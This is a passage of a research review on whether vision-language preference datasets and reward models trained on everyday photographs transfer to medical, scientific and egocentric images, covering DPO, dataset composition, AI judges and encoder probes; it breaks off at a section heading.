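# Do vision-language preference datasets built on photographs generalise to medical, scientific and egocentric images?

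## What is a vision-language preference dataset, and what would it mean for one to generalise?

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. A user can give it a photograph of a street and ask what a sign says, or give it a chest X-ray and ask whether a lung has collapsed. A vision-language preference dataset is a collection of comparisons that developers use to improve such a model. Each entry contains an image, a question about it and two answers, one marked as better.

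Much of the early vision-language preference data came from everyday photographs. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues, 2024) reviewed five published datasets, three of which took all their images from COCO, a public collection of captioned photographs of ordinary scenes. But people also want to use vision-language models on X-rays, scientific plots and video from head-mounted cameras. Asking whether a dataset generalises means asking whether what a model learns from the photographs also holds for these other images. That involves several questions, which need different experiments.

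### The model and its training

The common design has three parts. An image encoder divides the image into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers that describes it. A connector, usually a small network, converts each list into the form in which the language model represents words. The language model then takes the converted patches together with the question, processes them as it would words, and writes an answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The parts are separable enough that *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) trains only the connector.

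*Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference*, a survey by Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), describes the three usual stages of training. Pretraining teaches the model to relate images to language, typically using pictures with captions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then teaches it to follow instructions by imitating given answers token by token, without comparing them with worse ones. Preference training comes last and adds that comparison. Yu and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that most multimodal models still skipped this last stage.

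Larger projects now use a more elaborate version of this scheme. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes pretraining that first updated only the connector, using about 67 billion tokens, and then updated the whole model, using about two trillion. SFT used about 1.2 million examples, a third of which had no image. The model then learned from stronger models before going through reinforcement learning, in which it produces its own answers and receives a score for each. Fixed rules scored answers to tasks with a checkable solution, and other AI models scored answers to open-ended ones.

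### A preference pair

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, print a question about a photograph along with a correct answer and the answer that LLaVA, an early open vision-language model, actually gave. Side by side, the two answers make a preference pair:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Image | A photograph of a motorcycle parked at the side of a road, with nobody on it |
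| Question | "What is the gender of the person riding the motorcycle in the image?" |
| Chosen answer | "No one is riding the motorcycle in the image." |
| Rejected answer | "The person riding the motorcycle in the image is a woman." |

The rejected answer is fluent and relevant, but it describes a person who is not in the image. Researchers call this a hallucination, meaning a statement that the image does not support.

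A preference pair records which answer an annotator chose, but not why. The criterion is in the annotators' instructions, which Sun and colleagues publish for their dataset of 10,000 comparisons, collected at a cost of about $3,000. Their annotators were told to pick the answer with fewer hallucinations, and to consider helpfulness only when neither answer contained any. A preference dataset therefore reflects a criterion as well as a set of images, and a model trained on it has to infer that criterion from many choices that come without explanations.

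In one example from Sun and colleagues, a photograph shows a parked motorcycle with nobody on it. Before preference training, their model answered that the rider was a man. Afterwards, it answered that the motorcycle was parked and that the image gave too little information about the rider's gender, then added that the rider could be a man or a woman. This answer is more cautious, but it still doesn't say that the seat is empty. One example proves little, but it does show that making fewer false statements is not always the same as reading the image better, even on an easy photograph.

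### From pairs to a training signal

Turning verdicts into training requires a model of how verdicts arise. Write $I$ for the image, $x$ for the question, $y^+$ for the chosen answer and $y^-$ for the rejected one. Suppose that a function $r$ assigns every answer a number, its reward. The Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, says that the probability of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

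$$p(y^+ \succ y^- \mid I, x) = \frac{e^{r(I,x,y^+)}}{e^{r(I,x,y^+)} + e^{r(I,x,y^-)}} = \sigma\big(r(I,x,y^+) - r(I,x,y^-)\big)$$

The sign $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a reward one unit higher than the other gives 0.73.

A reward model is a model that learns $r$ from preference pairs in order to score answers. Sun and colleagues built theirs from a vision-language model that had been through SFT, with a final layer that outputs a single number in place of the next word. Training minimises

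$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(I,x,y^+,y^-)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(I,x,y^+) - r_\phi(I,x,y^-)\big)\Big]$$

where $\phi$ stands for the adjustable parameters of the reward model, $\mathcal{D}$ for the dataset, $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over its pairs and $\log$ for the natural logarithm. The loss is small when the chosen answers score well above the rejected ones.

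A preference pair only gives information about the difference in score between two answers to the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to both answers' scores leaves every predicted preference unchanged. With images, the prompt is the image plus the question, so the pairs cannot determine how a good answer about a photograph should score against a good answer about an X-ray.

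A developer can now use the reward model for reinforcement learning, raising the expected reward while a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the separate reward model, which they called direct preference optimisation (DPO). The best possible solution to the penalised problem has a known form: it multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solved for the reward, this gives $\beta$ times the logarithm of the new probability over the old, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That extra term cancels when one subtracts the reward of one answer from that of the other. What remains is a loss in terms of the model's own probabilities. The original work dealt with text; Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical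 Large Vision–Language Models*, write the version with an image, here averaged over the dataset:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(I,x,y^+,y^-)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid I,x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid I,x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid I,x)$ is the probability that the model being trained, with parameters $\theta$, gives to the whole answer $y$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model, normally taken after SFT. The positive number $\beta$ serves as the penalty, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the trained model closer to the reference.

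Take $\beta = 0.1$ and a moment partway through training. Suppose the log-probability ratio of the chosen answer is +2, so that the model now gives it about 7.4 times the reference probability. Suppose the ratio of the rejected answer is −3, or about a twentieth of the reference probability. Then

- the margin is $0.1 \times (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$;
- the implied probability that the chosen answer is better is $\sigma(0.5) \approx 0.62$;
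- the loss on this pair is $-\log \sigma(0.5) \approx 0.47$.

At the start of training both ratios are zero, the implied probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69, so the model has made progress on the pair. The next update pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected one down, with a weight of $\sigma(-0.5) \approx 0.38$. If the model had favoured the rejected answer by the same margin, the weight would have been 0.62, because the loss gives more weight to pairs the model orders wrongly.

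Ratios of −1 and −6 would give the same margin and loss, even though the chosen answer would be less likely than before training. This does happen, and the survey by Yu and colleagues lists a variant of DPO with an extra term to prevent it. A falling loss means that the model ranks the pair better, which doesn't guarantee that it would now write the better answer.

A general model prompted to choose the better of two answers, called a judge, can also rank answers without any preference pairs. Judges can label new pairs, supply rewards during training, as in Qwen3-VL, or grade the finished model.

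### What counts as another kind of image

Natural photographs are pictures of everyday scenes and objects taken in visible light with an ordinary camera. Medical images record a body for diagnosis or treatment, and they vary in kind. For example, one of Kim and colleagues' test sets spans radiology, pathology, dermatology and endoscopy. Scientific images include drawn figures, such as plots and diagrams, and images from instruments such as microscopes and telescopes. Egocentric images are taken from the viewpoint of the person acting, usually with a worn camera, and are often video.

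The categories overlap because images differ both in how they look and in what people want to know about them, and the two can vary independently. A phone photograph of a rash is optically a natural photograph, but its purpose is medical. A first-person photograph of a street can look like a holiday picture, and its egocentric viewpoint matters only when the question concerns the person behind the camera, such as whether it is safe to cross. An image of a stained tissue slide is both medical and scientific.

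### Input shift and criterion shift

*Model-Based Domain Generalization* (2021) distinguishes covariate shift, a change in the distribution of the inputs, from concept shift, a change in the distribution of the correct labels given the inputs. In preference data, the input is the image, the question and the two answers, and the label is the verdict on which answer is better. Covariate shift therefore corresponds to input shift, a change in the images and questions between training and use, and concept shift corresponds to criterion shift, a change in what makes one answer better than another.

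In input shift, the images and vocabulary change, but the criterion for choosing the better answer does not. For example, annotators may have compared answers about the number of cups on a kitchen table, while the model has to count cells under a microscope. The answer with the right count is still better. In criterion shift, the criterion changes even though the image and question stay the same. If the question about a street photograph is "What is happening here?", annotators who want a description will prefer the fuller of two accurate answers. A driver needs the shorter one, which mentions the child stepping off the kerb and leaves out the shopfronts.

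Criterion shift is the more serious of the two. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that predicts what students know, points out that a supervised model is trained to estimate the relation between input and label, so a change in that relation undermines what the model has learned. More data from the old source will not help, because even a reward model that copied the old annotators perfectly would prefer the wrong answer for the driver every time.

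A text-only experiment shows that this failure can be hard to notice. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained language models on preferences from a Reddit forum for engineers and tested them on one for cooks. When asked about the vegetables under a roasting turkey, a trained model explained at length how they soak up fat and prevent smoke and fires. A standard AI judge rated such answers as helpful. When Karouzos and colleagues instructed the judge to penalise answers in the wrong community's style, models trained only on the engineers' data lost three to four percentage points, while a model trained with DPO on synthetic cooking pairs gained about three and a half. The effect is modest, but the two forums are far more alike than holiday photographs and radiology images.

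### Three claims about transfer

"Preference training generalises to medical images" can mean three different things.

One sense of generalisation is data transfer, in which training on preference pairs from one domain improves a model's answers in another. The right way to test this is to train a model on photograph pairs, with no target-domain pairs at any stage of training, and have people who can read the target images compare its answers with those it gave before preference training. A second comparison, with a model trained only to imitate the chosen answers, shows whether learning from preference comparisons improves answers more than imitation alone.

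What counts as success needs some care, as another experiment by Karouzos and colleagues illustrates. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open language model, to summarise Reddit posts and then tested it on news articles as well. The scores give how often a judge preferred the model's summary to a human reference:

| Training on Reddit data | Reddit posts | News articles | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
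| SFT, then DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |

The Reddit preferences raised the score on news by 22 points, which is data transfer, but they also widened the gap between the two domains. The same result therefore looks like a success to someone who considers only the gain and a failure to someone who considers only the gap. The gain is the right measure of whether pairs from one domain improve answers in another, while the gap shows how far a score on photographs would overstate performance elsewhere.

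A developer might instead carry over only the training recipe, which includes the loss and the way of producing rejected answers, for example by having another model insert errors into correct ones. Method transfer means that a recipe developed on one domain works with preference pairs from another. Kim and colleagues tested this with eight adapted recipes, mostly from general-purpose work, and also tested a ninth designed for medicine. They applied all nine to two medical vision-language models, using pairs built from medical data. An advantage over SFT on the same medical material would support method transfer. Because the pairs were medical, the experiment can't show whether pairs built on photographs help with X-rays. Even if photograph pairs were useless for medical images, the recipe could still work with new medical pairs.

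Judge transfer is the claim that a reward model or judge that ranks answers well in one domain also does so in another. The claim can be tested by measuring how often the model agrees with experts on pairs of answers from the new domain, then comparing that rate with the 50 per cent expected by chance and with the rate at which the experts agree with one another. Success in one new domain does not guarantee success in the next. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained text reward models on labels from a weaker model and tested them on other datasets with the same broad aim of helpfulness. One model, trained with a technique meant to protect transfer, beat its weaker teacher by 0.3 points on the kind of data it was trained on and by 4.7 points on a second dataset, but scored 2.6 points below the teacher on a third.

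### Why one kind of evidence cannot stand in for another

Ranking answers and producing them are different abilities, even within a single model, so a good judge does not show that training will work. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to tell correct from incorrect round trips through a network that visit every point once, using the reward that DPO defines through the model's own probabilities. The model ranked 99.3 per cent of unseen pairs correctly but failed every time it had to produce such a route itself.

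An accurate reward model is not necessarily good for training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that reinforcement learning becomes extremely slow when the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the answers that the model in training is likely to produce. This holds even if the reward model orders every pair correctly, because accuracy measures only the order of the scores, not how far apart they are. A reward model can therefore suit one language model and be almost useless for another.

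Experiments on text support this. In *R-Align* (2026), the correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the models trained with it was between 0.22 and 0.38 on three benchmarks. Across the 17 reward models in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), accuracy on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than a tenth of the variation in the trained models' results, while accuracy on a benchmark of cultural knowledge, the target domain, explained more than 60 per cent. So a reward model's accuracy can help predict training results, but only if it is measured on the right domain, and a high score on photographs does not meet that condition for X-rays.

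The inference also fails in the other direction. A model might give better answers about X-rays after training on photographs simply because it has learned to make fewer claims. That improvement would be real, but it wouldn't show whether a reward model trained on the same pairs could tell a correct diagnosis from a plausible wrong one.

The only dependence between the claims is that experiments on data transfer and method transfer often use an AI judge to grade the answers. If the judge does not transfer, its errors affect the results of those experiments. Karouzos and colleagues found that their judge agreed with human annotators 62 to 80 per cent of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other, but it still gave the engineers' cooking advice good marks. The danger is greater with images, because a judge and a model that both learned from photographs may misread the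 same X-ray in the same way, and the judge will then mark the error as correct.

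## What images and judgements do the existing preference datasets contain?

The early public preference datasets consist largely of everyday photographs, and their labels mostly concern whether an answer mentions things that aren't in the picture. Later datasets are more mixed. About a tenth of the questions in VLFeedback, a large dataset from 2024, are about medical images, so if a model trained on all of it improves on X-rays, we can't tell whether photographs alone would have helped.

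### Where the images come from

Researchers seldom collect new images for a preference dataset. They take images and questions from an existing training set, have one or more models answer, and then compare or correct the answers. That training set can itself reuse images from an older dataset. For example, Sun and colleagues took the questions for their preference dataset, LLaVA-RLHF, from conversations used to train the LLaVA model, and those conversations were based on COCO photographs.

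*Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (Gunjal, Yin and Bas, 2023) presents M-HalDetect, in which people marked the errors in model-written descriptions of COCO images. In *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023), annotators corrected a model's answers. *VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) and *MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) provide larger and more varied collections. In HA-DPO and RLAIF-V, AI models did the judging, according to the survey by Yu and colleagues.

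| Dataset | Size | Source of the images | Who or what judged | What they judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-RLHF | 10,000 comparisons | LLaVA conversations, based on COCO | Crowdworkers | Hallucination first, then helpfulness |
| M-HalDetect | 16,000 descriptions of 4,000 images | COCO | 10 annotators | Accuracy of each part of a description |
| RLHF-V | 1,400 corrected answers | UniMM-Chat, a set of 1.1 million instructions | Human annotators | Hallucination |
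| HA-DPO | 6,000 or 10,000 pairs | Visual Genome, a collection of annotated photographs | GPT-4 | Hallucination |
| RLAIF-V | 83,000 entries | Seven datasets | Two AI models | Hallucination |
| VLFeedback | 82,385 questions, about 399,400 pairs | Ten datasets, including medical images and documents | GPT-4V | Helpfulness, faithfulness to the image, ethics |
| MM-RLHF | 29,997 questions, over 120,000 pairs | Five image collections, plus video and safety material | Over 50 annotators | Helpfulness, faithfulness to the image, ethics |

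The datasets' sizes are hard to compare, partly because one question with four answers can yield six pairs. For HA-DPO, the survey gives a size of 6,000 in one place and 10,000 in another. The M-HalDetect release is also smaller than its original description suggests. The version used in *Pre-Training Multimodal Hallucination Detectors with Corrupted Grounding Data* (2024) has 14,143 descriptions, including 3,164 for testing.

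Two other datasets didn't need anyone to compare answers, because the method used to make each pair determines which answer is labelled better. *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2024) describes POVID, a dataset of about 17,200 entries. Its rejected answers are correct answers into which GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, inserted plausible hallucinations. MMPR, a visual reasoning dataset, has 3.25 million entries. According to the survey, a model first answers with the image, and this becomes the chosen answer. The pipeline then cuts that answer short and has the model finish it without the image, which gives the rejected answer. This is cheap and needs no expert, but the label is only probably right, since the first answer may be wrong and the model may still guess correctly without the image.

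COCO's photographs came with captions and object boxes made by people, and later researchers relied on both. GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's conversations from these captions and boxes without seeing the images, so the questions tend to be about things the caption writers thought worth mentioning. Sun and colleagues gave their reward model five COCO captions with each COCO image to help it detect invented details in answers, but few hospital archives have five plain descriptions of every scan.

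### Which errors the labels mark

RLHF-V gives the clearest picture of what annotators found wrong. They rewrote only the faulty parts of each answer rather than ranking answers. The original became the rejected answer and the corrected version the chosen one. The average answer had 64 words and needed 2.65 corrections.

Yu, Yao and colleagues had a specific reason for working this way. They split the difference between a chosen and a rejected answer into three parts:

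$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n$$

Here $Y_p$ is what people prefer, such as a true statement in place of a false one. $Y_s$ is a superficial habit that happens to go with the better answers, such as using certain words, and $Y_n$ is random variation in wording. When annotators rank two independently written answers, the ranking mixes all three, and a model may learn the superficial habit instead of the preference. Correcting an answer in place removes most of $Y_s$ and $Y_n$. In principle, this helps transfer, because a habit of phrasing that suits descriptions of kitchens need not suit pathology reports.

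The corrections fell into these types:

| Type of error | Share of corrections |
|---|---|
| Objects | 41.2% |
| Positions | 20.3% |
| Numbers | 16.5% |
| Attributes, such as colour | 10.0% |
| Actions | 5.3% |
| Other | 6.8% |

78 per cent of the corrections concern what is in the picture, where it is or how many there are. Some of these errors have obvious medical counterparts, such as inventing a fracture (an object error) or confusing the left lung with the right (a position error). But the list of error types has no clear place for questions such as whether a shadow on a scan has grown since last year or whether a trend in a plot could be due to chance.

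For M-HalDetect, Gunjal and colleagues had InstructBLIP, an open vision-language model, describe each of 4,000 COCO photographs four times. Ten annotators then marked stretches of text as accurate, inaccurate or "analysis", or used a fourth label when they couldn't decide. "Analysis" covered interpretation and other subjective remarks that the image doesn't directly show, but annotators marked implausible ones as inaccurate.

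When Gunjal and colleagues merged "analysis" with "accurate" and trained a reward model on the two remaining labels, the model gave very high scores to interpretive remarks. They attributed this to acceptable analysis being easier to recognise than a correct factual description, and switched to a model with three labels so that answers full of commentary would no longer score highest. That makes sense for photographs, where a remark about a street's lively atmosphere is mostly padding, but users who ask about an X-ray often want an interpretation.

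The rejected answers also reflect mistakes made by particular models, mostly open models from 2023. A newer model may make different mistakes, in which case many of the pairs contrast a good answer with an error it would not make.

### VLFeedback is one-tenth medical

Li and colleagues deliberately went beyond photographs. They drew questions from ten existing datasets and published the number from each, from which the shares below follow:

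| Kind of question | Source datasets | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | SVIT, LLaVA | 42,437 | 51.5% |
| Misleading questions or complex visual reasoning | LRV, ComVint | 14,741 | 17.9% |
| Images with much text, such as documents and logos | LLaVAR | 13,770 | 16.7% |
| Medical and biomedical | LLaVA-Med, PMC-VQA | 8,225 | 10.0% |
| Attempts to provoke unsafe answers | RTVLM | 2,127 | 2.6% |
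| Standard academic tasks | M3IT | 687 | 0.8% |
| Decisions for an agent in an environment | PCA-EVAL | 398 | 0.5% |

The medical part of VLFeedback has 8,225 questions, nearly as many as the comparisons in all of LLaVA-RLHF. VLFeedback averages just under five pairs per question, so about 40,000 pairs are medical if they are spread evenly. Scientific and egocentric images have no comparable coverage. None of VLFeedback's ten sources is specifically about scientific plots, and PCA-EVAL, the closest to egocentric images, contributes one question in 200.

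VLFeedback includes medical questions, so a researcher would have to remove at least those before using it to test transfer from photographs. The same caution applies to MM-RLHF, which draws partly on VLFeedback.

All the labels come from GPT-4V. For each question, Li and colleagues picked at least four models at random from a pool of 12 and collected their answers. GPT-4V scored every answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, on faithfulness to the image and on ethics. In each pair of answers, the researchers marked the one with the higher average as chosen, and they left out pairs with equal averages. This cost about $0.004 per question.

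Because the three scores are weighted equally, the pairs may favour caution over a correct reading of a medical image. The ethics guideline covers whether an answer gives suitable warnings, or avoids giving advice, on sensitive topics "such as medical images". Suppose an answer reads a scan correctly but includes no warning, and gets 5 for helpfulness, 5 for faithfulness and 2 for ethics, an average of 4.0. A vaguer answer that sends the user to a doctor might get 3, 5 and 5, an average of 4.3, and win. That may be the right choice for a chatbot that anyone can use, but it is the wrong one for a radiologist. These scores are invented, and the real effect was probably small, since 11 of the 12 models averaged above 4 for ethics and low marks can't have been common.

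GPT-4V scored answers from 12 models, including itself. Its own answers averaged 4.70, and the next highest average was 3.95. GPT-4V may well have been the best model in the pool, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that it might favour answers like its own.

### How far the agreement check goes

Li and colleagues tested GPT-4V's judgements against those of six volunteers who knew the scoring guidelines. On 200 randomly chosen comparisons, the volunteers agreed with one another 76 per cent of the time, and GPT-4V agreed with them equally often. On another 200 comparisons, from the questions meant to provoke unsafe answers, the volunteers agreed with one another 69 per cent of the time and with GPT-4V 71 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues concluded that GPT-4V can stand in for human annotators "across diverse prompts".

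It helps to work out what 76 per cent means. Suppose every comparison has one right verdict, and two judges each find it with probability $p$, making their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.76$$

which gives $p \approx 0.86$. On that reading each judge is right about six times in seven, which is decent for such a subjective task. But the calculation depends on the mistakes being independent. Laypeople who look at an X-ray may well be misled by the same thing, and GPT-4V may be misled by it too. Agreement then stays high while accuracy falls.

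The sample is also too small to measure agreement within single domains. A random 200 comparisons would include about 20 medical ones and perhaps one from PCA-EVAL. With 20 comparisons, an agreement rate of 76 per cent has a margin of error of roughly 19 percentage points. The volunteers' stated qualification was that they knew the guidelines, which would not help them judge whether a lung has collapsed. The check supports using GPT-4V to judge VLFeedback's typical questions, most of which are not medical.

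GPT-4V, the judge, could be wrong even about an ordinary photograph. In one example from Li and colleagues, the question is whether there is an analogue clock with a white frame on the wall. One answer says there is and gives its position, while the other says there isn't. All the human annotators agreed that the clock was there, but GPT-4V missed it. It gave the correct answer 1 out of 5 for faithfulness and the false one 5, so the pair trains a model to deny that a visible object is present.

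### MM-RLHF has human judges and some video

Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, argue that the differences between answers are often too fine for AI judges to detect. They report that GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, did much worse than human experts at comparing answers. They therefore had more than 50 people score and rank answers over two months and explain their choices in writing. If all the answers to a question were equally bad, the annotators wrote a correct one, and if all were equally good, they made a rejected answer by adding deliberate errors.

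Zhang and colleagues started with more than ten million examples, used an image encoder to sort the pictures into 100 groups by visual similarity, and drew a sample from each group. Unusual kinds of image are more likely to be included this way than by sampling from the whole pool, where the most common kind would dominate. The resulting dataset has 23,763 questions about still images (79 per cent), 4,235 about video (14 per cent) and 1,999 about safety (7 per cent). The stills include mathematics problems, charts and medical images, but Zhang and colleagues break them down only by question format and answer length, so readers can't tell from their figures how much of the dataset is medical.

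The early preference datasets contain only still images, so the addition of video is welcome. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 text-answering models from 2025 or 2026, and all of them accept video, though video is not necessarily egocentric.

Eight experts in multimodal AI research checked the annotators' work. Their background qualified them to spot a miscounted object, but not to judge a diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that even skilled annotators can struggle to tell which answer is better when answers are long or involve specialised knowledge. The human labels in MM-RLHF are therefore probably more reliable than GPT-4V's on everyday scenes, but there is less reason to trust them on a pathology slide. The guidelines repeat VLFeedback's advice about warnings on medical images.

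### The usual hallucination tests show similar scenes

The tests that researchers normally use to evaluate these datasets draw on much the same kind of picture. Object HalBench, as Yu, Yao and colleagues set it up, takes 300 random photographs from COCO's validation set, a part of the collection that is reserved for testing. The model describes each one, and ChatGPT lists the objects that the description mentions. A program then compares this list with COCO's own object labels and reports two numbers:

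$$\text{mention rate} = \frac{\text{COCO objects mentioned but absent}}{\text{all COCO objects mentioned}}$$

$$\text{response rate} = \frac{\text{answers with at least one such object}}{\text{answers that mention any COCO object}}$$

If an answer describing a kitchen names ten objects and one isn't there, its mention rate is 10 per cent and it counts as hallucinated in the response rate. The test works because COCO's annotators exhaustively labelled a fixed list of everyday objects, and it can't detect invented objects that aren't on that list. If a model invented a tumour on a chest scan, the tumour would not count as a mention, and an answer that named none of the listed objects would be excluded from both rates.

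Preference datasets used for training can share images with the benchmarks used for testing. M-HalDetect, by Gunjal and colleagues, uses about a tenth of COCO's validation set. If Object HalBench draws its 300 photographs from the same release, about 30 of them should also be in M-HalDetect.

Sun and colleagues tried to avoid such overlap in MMHal-Bench by choosing images from OpenImages, another public photograph collection, and writing new questions. But they organised the 96 questions around 12 groups of objects from COCO, including furniture, food, animals and vehicles, so the subjects are still familiar. They also made the test harder, though no broader, by keeping only questions on which one version of LLaVA hallucinated.

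Grading is also a problem, because the GPT-4 model that Sun and colleagues used couldn't see images. It compared each answer with a list of object names and a human-written reference answer. Sun and colleagues found that it agreed with people on 94 per cent of the answers from two models. But Yu, Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4 could not reliably detect hallucinations this way, because the reference text leaves out too much of what the image shows. They had people check the answers instead. They also built MHumanEval, a test in which people mark every kind of hallucination. Its 146 examples come from Object HalBench and MMHal-Bench, so it improves the grading but adds no new images.

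Even on photographs, the choice of test greatly affects the measured improvement. RLHF-V's final model gave 75.8 per cent fewer answers with invented objects than the starting model on Object HalBench, but only 34.8 per cent fewer on MHumanEval. Part of the gap may come from MHumanEval's short questions, which give the model fewer chances to invent objects, and part from its human graders, who can count invented objects that are missing from COCO's list.

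Two other common tests differ mainly in format. POPE consists of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present in a COCO photograph, and AMBER grades answers without using a language model. Sun and colleagues point out that a model's yes-or-no answers sometimes contradict its own detailed descriptions. For example, a model can answer "no" when asked whether a picture contains a dog, but still mention one when describing the scene.

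## Why might preferences learned from photographs fail on other images, and why might they carry over?

In their survey, Yu and colleagues describe preference training as crucial for generalising to unseen domains, but later argue that fields such as medicine differ so much from general image understanding that they need specialised alignment. Both claims could be true, because preference training changes several things in a model at once, and only some of them depend on the kind of image.

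Preferences learned from photographs could fail on X-rays for four reasons, each of which would have different effects. The image encoder may miss the visual difference that matters, specialists may want a different kind of answer, the annotators may have been unable to tell which answer was right, or the preference pairs may have taught a shortcut such as "shorter is better".

### The encoder may not register the difference

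An image reaches the language model only as the numbers that the encoder produces. Write $f(I)$ for those numbers, and suppose that an X-ray $I_1$ with a collapsed lung and an X-ray $I_2$ without one give the same numbers. Then for every answer $y$,

$$f(I_1) = f(I_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \pi_\theta(y \mid I_1, x) = \pi_\theta(y \mid I_2, x)$$

whatever the language model has learned. Preference training that leaves the encoder alone could make the model more cautious about both X-rays, but it couldn't make it right about both. Real encoders seldom produce exactly equal numbers, though a tiny difference may be almost as useless. If this is the problem, more photograph pairs won't help while the encoder stays frozen, and a simple classifier that works directly from the encoder's numbers will fail on the same images.

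Jeddi, Shaban and colleagues (2026), in *When Does RL Help Medical VLMs?*, ran such a classifier, known as a linear probe, on 12 medical image tasks. They froze the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model, and trained the probe on its output. They also put the tasks to the whole model as multiple-choice questions, and did the same with OctoMed, a model that had been through SFT on medical data. Five of the tasks show how much the results vary:

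| Task | Probe on the general model's encoder | General model's answers | OctoMed's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of blood cell | 96.2% | 13.2% | 76.0% |
| Pneumonia on chest X-rays | 92.5% | 50.5% | 86.0% |
| Types of tissue on pathology slides | 89.1% | 26.5% | 64.5% |
| Abdominal organs on CT scans | 85.3% | 14.4% | 18.7% |
| Types of kidney cell | 48.3% | 10.4% | 12.7% |

The general model's 13 per cent on blood cells is about what guessing among the eight types would give, even though its encoder separates them almost perfectly. OctoMed reached 76 per cent with the same probe score, so the general model's trouble lay in connecting the encoder's output to the right words. Kidney cells fit the encoder explanation better, since the probe reached only 48 per cent, against 72 per cent for a specialised vision model. The organ results fit neither explanation well, because the encoder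 separates the organs fairly well but medical SFT barely helped.

A probe learns from labelled medical images, so a high score shows that the features it was trained on contain the relevant information. It doesn't show that preference pairs built on photographs would teach a language model to use that information.

A larger comparison also points towards the language side. *Beyond Symmetric Alignment* (Gambetti, Soares and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 general-purpose models that combine an image encoder with a text encoder. These models, of which CLIP is the best known, learn to give a picture and its caption similar lists of numbers, and developers often reuse their image encoders in larger vision-language models. The researchers ran each model on two photograph collections, COCO and Flickr30k, and two medical ones, ROCO (radiology images with captions) and MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays with reports).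 This gave 52 model-dataset pairs, half of them medical.

Their measure starts from the directions along which the image representations vary most. For direction $k$, let $\lambda_k$ be the variance of the images along it and $\rho_k$ the correlation between the images and their matching texts. The score is

$$S_{\text{image}} = \frac{\sum_k \lambda_k\,|\rho_k|}{\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

summed over the top tenth of the directions. It is high when the texts vary along with the images in the respects in which the images differ most. Starting from the main directions of the texts instead gives $S_{\text{text}}$.

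| Average over 26 model-dataset pairs | Photographs | Medical images |
|---|---|---|
| $S_{\text{image}}$ | 0.598 | 0.280 |
| $S_{\text{text}}$ | 0.606 | 0.231 |
| Mean of the two | 0.602 | 0.256 |
| $S_{\text{image}} - S_{\text{text}}$ | −0.008 | +0.049 |

The last row gives the study's main finding, a difference between two scores that measures how lopsided the alignment is rather than its level. This difference was −0.008 on photographs, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and +0.049 on medical data. It was positive for all 13 models on both medical datasets, though far larger on ROCO (0.082) than on MIMIC-CXR (0.015). Alignment itself changed much more, falling from 0.602 on photographs to 0.256 on medical data.

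Gambetti and colleagues interpret a positive imbalance as a sign that the text encoder is the weaker part. They do not settle on a cause, because clinical reports may contain stock phrases and severity terms that match nothing visible in the image.

None of this shows whether a preference would transfer. The measure describes how images and texts vary together across a whole dataset, while a preference pair can depend on one faint shadow. It also concerns text encoders, which a vision-language model replaces with a language model. Even a model with a high score can match images to captions poorly. PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, scored 0.612 on ROCO, about the same as the general models on photographs, but it ranked the right caption first for fewer than 5 per cent of the images.

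### Specialists may want a different answer

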